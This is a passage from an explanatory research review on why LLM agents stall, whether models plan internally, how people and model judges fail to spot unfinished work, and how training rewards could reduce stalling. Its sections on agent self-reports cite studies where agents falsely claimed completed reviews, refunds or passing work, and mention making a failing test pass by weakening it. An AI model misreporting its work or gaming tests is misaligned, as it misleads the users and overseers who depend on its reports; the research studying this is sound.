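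Reinforcement learning can bring real models closer to this, because it makes an early action more likely when the run goes on to succeed. Wang and colleagues' own results on ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, give this some support. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting, succeeded in 77.4% of tasks, and an agent using FLARE succeeded in 77.8%, a difference of less than one task out of 200. Without lookahead, FLARE's underlying agent succeeded in 61.3%. Wang and colleagues credit the trained agent with partial lookahead, so the result fits their view that looking ahead matters, but it suggests that a model can learn much of this without an external search.

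The knowledge-graph experiments also imposed the greedy rule on the model, because in the single-step condition the software always took the highest-scoring move. A reasoning model can look ahead by writing out what would happen after each action before choosing one. Larger models do this well enough to solve hard planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and used software to check every plan.

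| Solver | Tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| Best specialised planning program | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |

Several of the correct plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks when the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so it wasn't relying only on familiar words. Reasoning can therefore produce planning in the largest models.

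These models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks and the best planning program solved 22. Planning ability also varies between recent models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that, without extra planning software, Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of an easier set of planning tasks, while GPT-5.4 did much worse. In all these tests, the prompt contained every rule and object and the model wrote its whole plan in advance, whereas an agent usually has to discover the situation as it goes.

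### What a model works out before it writes

A written plan is visible, but a model could also plan internally. At each token, it computes hidden states, long lists of numbers that it uses to predict what comes next. Researchers can train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict something about the later text from these numbers.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, did this on 12 kinds of task with Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. In one task, the models had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list, counting in writing as they went through it. With only the last digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 51%, no better than a guess. After the last digit, the probability rose to 97% for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B.

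The probes found little foresight elsewhere either. For the smaller model, the probe's five best guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy was generally lower for later tokens. Early hidden states also poorly predicted how long the reasoning would be, except on tasks where the length of the input reveals it. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could sometimes predict the answer almost immediately. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues treat them as a rough impression of the answer, not as a plan.

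The counting result is weaker evidence against planning than it looks. A person can plan to count every digit without knowing the total. The experiment shows that the model hadn't computed the answer in advance, but the model may still have represented the procedure it was going to follow.

Poetry gives clearer evidence of planning, because the model needs to end a line with a word that rhymes. In 2025, Anthropic described how its model Claude completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the hidden states already represented candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", although the researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words before it. In 25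 other poems, they inserted an arbitrary planned word, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

### How common is this kind of planning?

Newer studies of open models agree that information about a coming rhyme is often present early, but they disagree about how much the models use it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the plan?*. They altered the hidden states at the end of a poem's first line to push the model toward a different rhyme. Before the change, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Both the rhyme and the words before it changed, and Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1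 billion parameters plan in this way.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the model's representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Qwen3-14B met this test over a very short distance. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" partly because it already represented "accountant". In couplets, the researchers could often change the rhyme in the larger models, but the words before it didn't make the new rhyme more likely, so the models seemed to have a target rhyme without preparing for it.

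Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, propose how a model can rhyme without storing a plan. They replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although probes could read information about the rhyme there. Changing the hidden state at the last word of the first line did affect the rhyme, so these models apparently looked back at that word when they needed it. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess from word frequencies.

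The rhyme results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' findings. In a couplet, the first line fixes the rhyme and the target is only about eight tokens away, so the model can choose "rabbit" without solving anything first. The answer in the counting task depends on work the model hasn't finished. Long agent tasks are often more like the counting task, because the right action at step 200 may depend on a test result that doesn't exist at step 1.

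Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but didn't test, that reinforcement learning may encourage more internal planning because the model has to continue from its own poor choices during training. Xu and colleagues' smaller model was trained with reinforcement learning and still showed little planning, but it is too small for us to infer much about the best models of late 2026. Other kinds of training may also encourage planning. Noci and colleagues trained models to work several steps ahead in their hidden states before writing a token, which improved their results on Sudoku.

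### Better actions that the model doesn't take

According to the greedy-policy argument, agents fail because their scores contain too little information about the future. An agent might also have that information and fail to use it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this second failure in three open models. In one task, the agent had 24 moves to reach the goal in a maze on a 5 × 5 grid. It could see only the neighbouring squares but kept a record of those it had already seen. The agent got into a loop, alternating between the same two actions, in 81.2% of runs for Qwen2.5-7B, 41.6% for Qwen2.5-32B and 32.5% for GPT-OSS-20B.

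The researchers trained a probe to rank the possible moves from the model's hidden states. The best move was determined by the shortest route on the part of the map the agent had seen. Depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 34–58% of situations. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In a simulated online shop, these two figures were 40–44% and 8–13%.

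A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract the better move from a model's hidden states, but the model may not have compared the moves itself. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the hidden states during new runs to favour the move the probe rated best. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 30 of 100 mazes instead of 14, and the share of its runs with loops fell from 85% to 64%. The other two models solved six and nine more mazes, which could partly be chance. The software also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best legal move, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the results suggest some loops happen because useful information has too little influence on the model's choice.

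### Does an agent keep using its plan?

An agent can write its plan down, so it doesn't have to keep it in its hidden states. The plan still has to affect later actions. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to write a plan near the start of ALFWorld tasks. They then replayed the same actions and results with the plan removed from the history, and compared the model's hidden states before each action with and without it:

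distance = 1 − cos(h(with plan), h(without plan))

The distance is 0 if the two states point in the same direction. It averaged 0.453 before the first action that followed the plan and 0.110 before the second.

This doesn't show that the model forgot its plan. After the first action, both histories contained the reasoning and action that the plan had produced, so the plan could still have an indirect effect. The histories also differed in length. The pattern didn't hold in a small test with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before acting. In that test, the distance grew over time.

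Mehta and Datta also tested whether keeping the plan in the context helps when the harness deletes older messages. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% when it kept only its instructions and the last four messages, and 20.7% when it also kept the plan. In a separate test on 30 tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the context changed the number of solved tasks by at most one. A plan lists what to do, but an agent also needs to know which steps it has finished and what it found. Most of the plans had no more than eight steps, so these tests can't show whether an agent could follow a plan through hundreds of actions.

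## Why does fluent output hide a stalled task?

Text is the easiest part of a run to assess, but it's weak evidence of progress. In experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell which answers were correct. Automated judges did little better than chance at spotting agents that wrongly claimed success. When agents skipped some of the files they had to review, most of their reports described the review as complete or didn't mention the skipped files. Checking the state of the work directly is more reliable, though useful exploration can look like a stall.

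Most of this research is about wrong or unfinished work that an agent presents as done, not about stalls as they happen. But in both cases, an observer has to notice that the text doesn't match the state of the work.

### What people see

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

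The researchers used AUC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had information about their own reliability that didn't reach the reader.

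A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra text made answers more convincing without helping participants judge them.

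*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found a similar imbalance in an experiment with 1,364 people. Participants who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence improved from 62.4% to 69.9% accuracy, but their own confidence rose about twice as much, from 68.5% to 84.5%.

People who supervise an agent can also run its work and inspect the results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect that passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

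In one task, the agent's billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Most participants did some extra checking, but often not the kind that could expose the defect:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
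| Made only general extra checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted test | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is tentative. If the pattern is real, people watching a stalled agent may miss the problem when its calls all succeed, as Funnel's repeated queries did, because no visible failure prompts them to check.

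Seeing more of an agent's trajectory doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a computer-use agent's steps with summaries in between. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

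According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers may also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so we know less about how well people catch problems in their actual work.

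### What automated judges see

Developers often ask another language model to judge whether an agent succeeded, and this judge usually reads only the task and the trajectory. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that can inspect the agent's environment, includes a prompt for an ordinary judge that supplies just those two things and asks for a verdict of true or false. The tool results in the trajectory may show that the agent failed, but if they don't, the judge can't query the database or open the finished file to check.

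*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested judges on runs where an agent claimed success but the state of the environment showed otherwise. The runs came from tau2-bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, produced 1,730 failed runs. In 616 (36%), the agent ended with a false claim, such as announcing a refund it hadn't made.

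The rate was 45% of failures for the airline and about 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the phone company, where the simulated customer could also check the state. The phone company's rate might be lower because the customer could contradict a false claim, but the phone tasks differ in other ways too.

Five judge models then scored a sample of these runs for failure. The best AUC, meaning the chance that a false success gets a higher failure score than a real success, was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. With the message included, Sonnet scored 0.58, and adding the full task specification raised that only to 0.63. A person reviewing the 10% of runs to which the best judge gave the highest failure scores would have caught 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% if the runs had been picked at random.

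A simple word-count classifier trained on labelled runs caught 72% at the same review rate. Half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on one business and tested it on another. Still, its success shows that the runs contained evidence the judges weren't using.

The judges apparently gave too much weight to confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to complete when the agent ended with confident claims than when it admitted the problem. This can't be the whole explanation, since removing the closing message improved Sonnet's score only modestly.

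Advani also reports an AUC of no more than 0.54 on AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls. The test compared runs that falsely claimed success with runs that admitted failure. An accurate judge would mark both as failures, so an AUC near 0.5 doesn't mean that the judges were wrong.

We can't tell from these figures what share of unfinished runs a judge would accept, because that depends on the threshold the developer sets. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

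Judges can also mistake success for failure. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined difficult errors by judges of phone-using agents. Some judges accepted a failure because the final screen looked right or because the agent had done part of the task. Others rejected a success because a change, such as a setting the agent had switched inside an app, wasn't visible on screen. A judge that could read the setting directly wouldn't need to guess from a screenshot.

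### What agents report about their own work

An agent should be in a better position than either of these observers, because it chose every action and received every result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accurately report what they did. It gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the agent's own record of tool calls. Each task's files fit within every model's context window.

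A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. Under this lenient test, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows five of the models, and its last three columns cover only the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Read every file | Falsely claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
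| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

The false claims hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew the review was incomplete. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to agent work in general.

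Laboratories now measure this behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure, and more often follows instructions to say something false if it judges the harm to be low. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

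Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, relays more specific results from Anthropic's earlier card for Fable 5. Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests were failing and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 was nearly always honest about failing tests, yet in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews it hid the fact that it had left files unread. This may be because a failing test leaves an error message in the context, while an unread file leaves nothing. To notice an unread file, the agent has to compare the list of files with its record of what it opened. A stall may be hard to notice for the same reason, since no message in the context shows that the last ten steps achieved nothing.

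*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that users had described online, and 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. In one, the agent said it had updated 15 files but had left one of them unchanged. The reports come only from people who noticed a failure, so they can't show how often agents misrepresent their work.

### Mistaken, or with reason to doubt?

An agent that falsely reports success may have had no evidence that the work was unfinished, or it may have had that evidence in its context. A transcript can often show which. If the evidence was missing, the agent needs a better check. Otherwise, it needs to use the evidence it already has.

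*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case close to an honest mistake. An agent had to create the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two relevant tests passed, and the agent announced that all tasks were complete. But its code stopped before creating the indexes if a table's keys already had a certain form. The agent could have found this by rereading its code, but no result had indicated a problem.

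In another case, an agent said that a program should start normally, although its test hadn't used the program's actual services. The agent had reason to doubt its report, because its context showed the limits of the test. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in the study.

The false claims that Smyth and colleagues counted also contradicted evidence in the agent's own record. But the experiments on long contexts showed that models can fail to use information they could recite if asked. An agent that claims to have read every file may never have checked its record, or it may make the claim despite having internal information that it is false. Smyth and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusion about intent. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, but didn't test this.

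Chen and colleagues faced the same limit with their simulated houses. Some models reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the camera images or used the report as a default way to end the episode, and their behaviour alone can't show which. The opposite error also occurred. When InternVL3.5-38B failed to report success after bringing a house into the required state, it mostly kept moving around.

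Qwen3-Max-Thinking made a false claim in 79% of its failed customer-service runs, the highest rate of the eight models. Advani found that its written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. That looks more like a failure to check than a deliberate lie, but a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how it reached its answer. Stronger evidence would have to come from the model's hidden states, perhaps through a probe like the one Luo and colleagues used in their mazes.

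### What passing tests miss

Tests can expose an agent's false report because they check what the program does. But they don't measure how hard the program will be to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, first published in March 2026) measured both as agents repeatedly extended their own code.

The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python files, then has to add support for other programming languages and more complicated search patterns. If it built assumptions about Python into the whole program, it has to rewrite much of the code.

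The researchers tracked verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match known wasteful patterns, and erosion, which shows how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. For erosion, each function *f* gets a weight

m(f) = C(f) · √S(f)

where *C* is the number of independent paths through the function and *S* is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with *C* above 10. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions with 3 paths and 16 lines each, they weigh 12 apiece, or 120 together, and erosion is 200/320, or about 63%.

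Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches instead of moving the shared logic into a separate function. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, while average verbosity was 0.44 and 0.19, respectively. Erosion also rose in human projects, but in only 53% of them.

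A narrow set of tests can miss even ordinary failures. The core tests cover features that are stated or shown in the specification. GPT-5.5, the best model by the strictest measure, passed them at 66.8% of stages, but it passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at only 14.8%.

Across the models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per stage more than doubled. Poor code may be partly responsible, but later stages may also require harder features, and the results don't separate the two. An agent can complete one feature in a way that makes the next harder to build, and tests of the first feature won't reveal the problem.

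### Measuring the state of the work

A harness or a person can track progress without relying on the agent's account. Three useful measures are:

- **Subgoals completed:** how many of the task's required conditions now hold.
- **Tests newly passed:** how many tests have started passing since the last step, minus any that have started failing.
- **New information per action:** how many lines in the latest result the agent hadn't already read or written.

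If R(t) is the set of lines in the result of step *t*, and K(t) is the set of lines the agent had read or written before that result arrived, the new information is

n(t) = | R(t) \ K(t) |

which counts the lines in R(t) that aren't in K(t). Smyth and colleagues used a related count to measure how much of the material an agent had read in a whole review. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time if all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool results, but only 1.8% of the time otherwise. Reading the right lines doesn't guarantee success, but an agent rarely succeeds without them.

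In a made-up run, an agent has to add business customers' tax numbers to a shop's invoices. It has two subgoals, which are to show the numbers on the web page and in the PDF. Eight of the project's ten tests pass at the start. The harness runs all the tests after every step but shows the agent the results only when it requests them.

| Step | What the agent writes and does | Subgoals done | Tests passing | New lines |
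|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll start with how the invoice page gets customer details." Opens the page's code. | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 120 |
| 2 | "The tax number is missing here, so I'll add it." Edits the page. | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 3 | "Now I'll run the tests." The PDF test fails. | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 | 6 |
| 4 | "I'll check that the new field is in the right place." Opens the page's code again. | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
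| 5 | "A clearer field name should avoid confusion." Renames the field. | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 6 | "Let me confirm that this resolves the failure." Runs the tests and gets the same error. | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 7 | "The PDF may be sensitive to layout, so I'll simplify it." Edits the page's spacing. | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 8 | "I'll verify every use of the tax number." Searches the page's code. | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
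| 9 | "I'll add a note to make this easier to maintain." Adds a comment. | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 10 | "The page is now clean and consistent. One final test run." Gets the same error. | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 | 0 |

The PDF comes from a separate template that the agent never opens. The agent's commentary stays plausible throughout, but all three measures do not change after step 3. An exact-repeat detector would flag only steps 6 and 10, where the agent reruns the tests and gets the same error, even though rerunning tests after an edit is normally good practice.

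The measures work best together because any one of them can miss progress. At step 1, the agent completes no subgoals and fixes no tests, but it learns how the page works. At step 2, it reads nothing new but finishes half the task.

### When useful work looks like a stall

Suppose the agent had instead spent steps 4 to 10 reading seven other files in search of the PDF template. The subgoal and test measures would have been just as flat, but the measure of new information would have been high, which is a reason to let the agent continue. However, that measure counts irrelevant lines as much as relevant ones, so an agent wandering through unrelated files would also score well.

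What counts as a warning sign depends on the task. On AppWorld, false successes typically involved a long series of read-only calls followed by a claim of completion. This pattern is suspicious if the agent was supposed to place an order, but reading data may be enough if the user only asked how much they spent last month.

Thinking can also look like inactivity. In the study of people supervising a coding agent, participants who fixed a silent defect took nearly twice as long as those who missed it, and spent more of their time not typing (62% versus 43%). An agent may likewise work out a solution from material it has already read, and all three measures would stay at zero until it made the edit.

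Rereading a file is harder to classify as progress or stalling if the harness has summarised the agent's history, because the agent may need those lines again. Counting lines as new only if they are missing from the current context avoids mistaking a necessary reread for a stall. However, an agent that keeps losing and rereading the same file would then appear to learn something every time.

Tests can understate or overstate progress. An agent that splits a 240-line function into smaller ones may fix no tests and briefly break several, even though the change makes the next feature easier to add. It can also make a failing test pass by weakening the test. Subgoals avoid some of these problems, but someone has to list them correctly in advance, which is hard when part of the task is finding out what needs doing.

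These measures are therefore more useful for deciding when to look closely than for proving that an agent is stuck. At step 5 of the invoice run, an observer couldn't have known whether the agent was about to look for the template. By step 10, after two identical test failures and seven steps without new information, intervening would have been reasonable.

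## Which changes to training, models or software reduce stalling?

If something causes stalling, removing it should reduce stalling. Writing from left to right seems an unlikely cause, because models that write differently also repeat failed actions. Training small agents to prefer a stronger agent's runs to their own made them less repetitive and more accurate. On a hard design problem, a series of fresh agents did better than one long run, even when they inherited only code. Splitting a task into single steps can remove nearly all errors, but only if somebody already knows the steps. Most of these changes alter several things at once, so they don't isolate one cause.

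Thinking before answering, simulated lookahead, predicting extra tokens and training on loops also help some models on some tasks.

### Models that don't write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts an answer as a row of blanks. It predicts many of them at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and repeats this until no blanks are left. It can use words on both sides of a blank to fill it. If committing to one token at a time caused loops, these models should loop less.

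Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*. They ran four diffusion models and two autoregressive ones as agents in text-based household tasks, science experiments and navigation puzzles, with up to 30 steps per task. The diffusion models fell into retry loops, defined as repeating the same action at least three times in a row, much more often than the autoregressive models. In one run, FdLLM-7B had to find and cool a pan. It went to cabinet 1, saw a bowl and a plate, and then tried twice more to go to cabinet 1. Both times it gave the same reason for going, word for word, and the environment replied that nothing happened.

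| Model | Type | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Autoregressive | 45.0% | 62.1% |
| Ministral-8B | Autoregressive | 31.8% | 54.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| FdLLM-7B | Diffusion | 3.1% | 8.9% |
| DVar-8B | Diffusion | 2.0% | 8.9% |

Lu and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model spreads its attention over the whole sequence, which weakens the effect of the newest result. That explanation is theoretical, and there are simpler ones. The models are all about the same size, but their training differs a lot. Dream and FdLLM started from Qwen2.5, which is a generation older than the Qwen3 model they were compared with, and LLaDA was built from scratch. The researchers gave none of them any training as agents, and they acknowledge that such training might reduce the failures. A weak agent also has more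 time to loop, because it keeps going until the step limit while a successful one stops.

Changing how the software fills the blanks, without changing the model, also raised FdLLM-7B's success rate on the household tasks from 3.3% to 10.4%. Advice from another model helped less. When Qwen3-8B gave DVar-8B feedback after every step, DVar-8B completed three of the 134 household tasks, up from one.

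Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *DLLM Agent*. They trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 7 billion parameters, on the same agent runs and gave them the same tools. On 110 hard web-research questions in Chinese, each model answered 17 correctly (15.5%).

| Agent | Correct | Tool calls | Turns (limit 15) | Runs with a malformed action |
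|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 15.5% | 7.5 | 14.8 | 1.9% |
| Diffusion | 15.5% | 6.7 | 13.0 | 6.4% |
| Diffusion, with noise also added to the history in training | 14.5% | 6.8 | 15.0 | 6.2% |

Zhen and colleagues interpret the shorter runs as a sign that diffusion models settle on a good plan earlier. The diffusion agent wrote an explicit overall plan in 62% of runs, compared with 38% for the other agent. But five in six runs failed, and a shorter failed run may only mean that the agent gave up sooner. The reduction in turns also disappeared when the researchers changed one detail of the diffusion model's training (last row), so generating text by diffusion doesn't guarantee it. The diffusion agent backtracked less on questions where both agents found the answer, but there were at most 17 of these.

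Neither study fully removes left-to-right order. Zhen and colleagues' diffusion model wrote in blocks and was trained partly on ordinary next-token prediction. All the agents in both studies also chose one action and read its result before choosing the next, which an agent can't avoid because it has to act before it can see what happened. The results therefore provide little evidence about LeCun's broader hope for a different kind of model, but they do show that an agent can loop without writing one token at a time.

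### What a reward for finished work can teach

Reinforcement learning keeps the left-to-right model and changes what the training favours. Next-token training makes every token of an existing text more probable, whether or not it contributed to anything. In the common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes the text x itself, and its parameters move in the direction

A · Σ(t) ∇ log p( x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1) )

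Here ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises the quantity after it fastest. A is the run's advantage, or how much more reward the run earned than the average attempt at the same task. Training makes above-average runs more probable and below-average runs less probable. It also gives the model practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

This should discourage stalls that make a run fail. It does much less to discourage stalls in a run that eventually succeeds, because every token gets the same A. If the sales-export agent rereads its code five times before starting the database and then finishes the task, the training reinforces the rereading along with the useful step. Useless steps should turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects should roughly cancel out, but only over many runs.

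Reinforcement learning can also make models worse. *RAGEN* (2025) used it to train small models on games that take several turns, such as Sokoban. Their reasoning was varied at first but later shrank to a few stock phrases, repeated in almost any situation, and their performance fell. *RAGEN* calls this the "Echo Trap". Before the collapse, repeated attempts at the same task began to earn more similar rewards. When every attempt earns the same reward, A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from that task. Training mainly on tasks with more varied rewards delayed the collapse.

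A reward for the result can therefore cause repetition as well as remove it. The reward in such games depends on the moves, so a model can earn it even when its reasoning is empty. These were small models from early 2025, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train much more capable agents. Sinha and colleagues also found that the models that resisted self-conditioning were reasoning models, which have usually had this kind of training.

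### Rewarding progress within a run

A single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, prove this for tasks made of *n* subproblems, each of which the model solves with probability *p* once it has what it needs. With one reward at the end, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the training shrinks in proportion to

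p^(n/2)

The run's reward is 1 with probability q = p^n and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is about √q = p^(n/2) when q is small.

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to reward each part of a run for the progress it makes. They start with one reference solution for each task and list the intermediate results it passes through, such as the lemmas in a proof. If φ(t) is the number of those results the run has reached by the end of segment *t*, the segment's reward is

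r(t) = φ(t) − φ(t−1)

A segment that only repeats earlier work gets zero.

The table shows both kinds of reward for a hypothetical chain of steps, where the model gets each step right 90% of the time if the earlier ones were right. The last two columns show the average total reward divided by its standard deviation, a simple proxy for the training signal.

| Steps | Runs needed for one success, on average | One reward at the end | Reward for each step |
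|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.73 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 194 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 37,649 | 0.005 | 0.95 |

When training rewards each step, the signal is nearly the same at 100 steps as at 50. If the subproblems are independent, the signal improves in proportion to the square root of the task's length.

A model rewarded for intermediate results might learn to collect them and never finish. A run that reaches the goal by a shorter route would also earn less than one that follows the reference solution and fails near the end. Fu and colleagues avoid both problems by giving credit for every earlier result that a later one makes unnecessary, so reaching the goal earns the full reward by any route. They prove that if some model can reach the goal with certainty, the best possible models under this reward are the same as those under a single reward at the end.

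In experiments on chains of matrix operations, sets of separate arithmetic puzzles and artificial maths problems, the advantage of segment rewards grew with task length. On real maths problems that the model almost never solved, training with one reward at the end made no progress, while segment rewards improved performance.

This supports the idea that models fail to learn decisive steps because training gives too little information about them, as in the star graphs, where only one token needed a real decision. However, the experiments didn't measure stalls. The method also takes more work than an ordinary reward, because somebody has to supply a reference solution for every task and the training software has to judge which results each part of a run has reached.

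The method also assumes that a run can't lose progress. This is reasonable for a proof, since a lemma stays proved whatever the model writes next, but less reasonable for a coding agent. Kim and colleagues found agents that wrote a nearly correct patch and then overwrote it, and a count that can only go up would still include that patch. For these agents, φ would have to measure the current state of the code, so that breaking it earned a negative reward.

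### Copying a stronger agent

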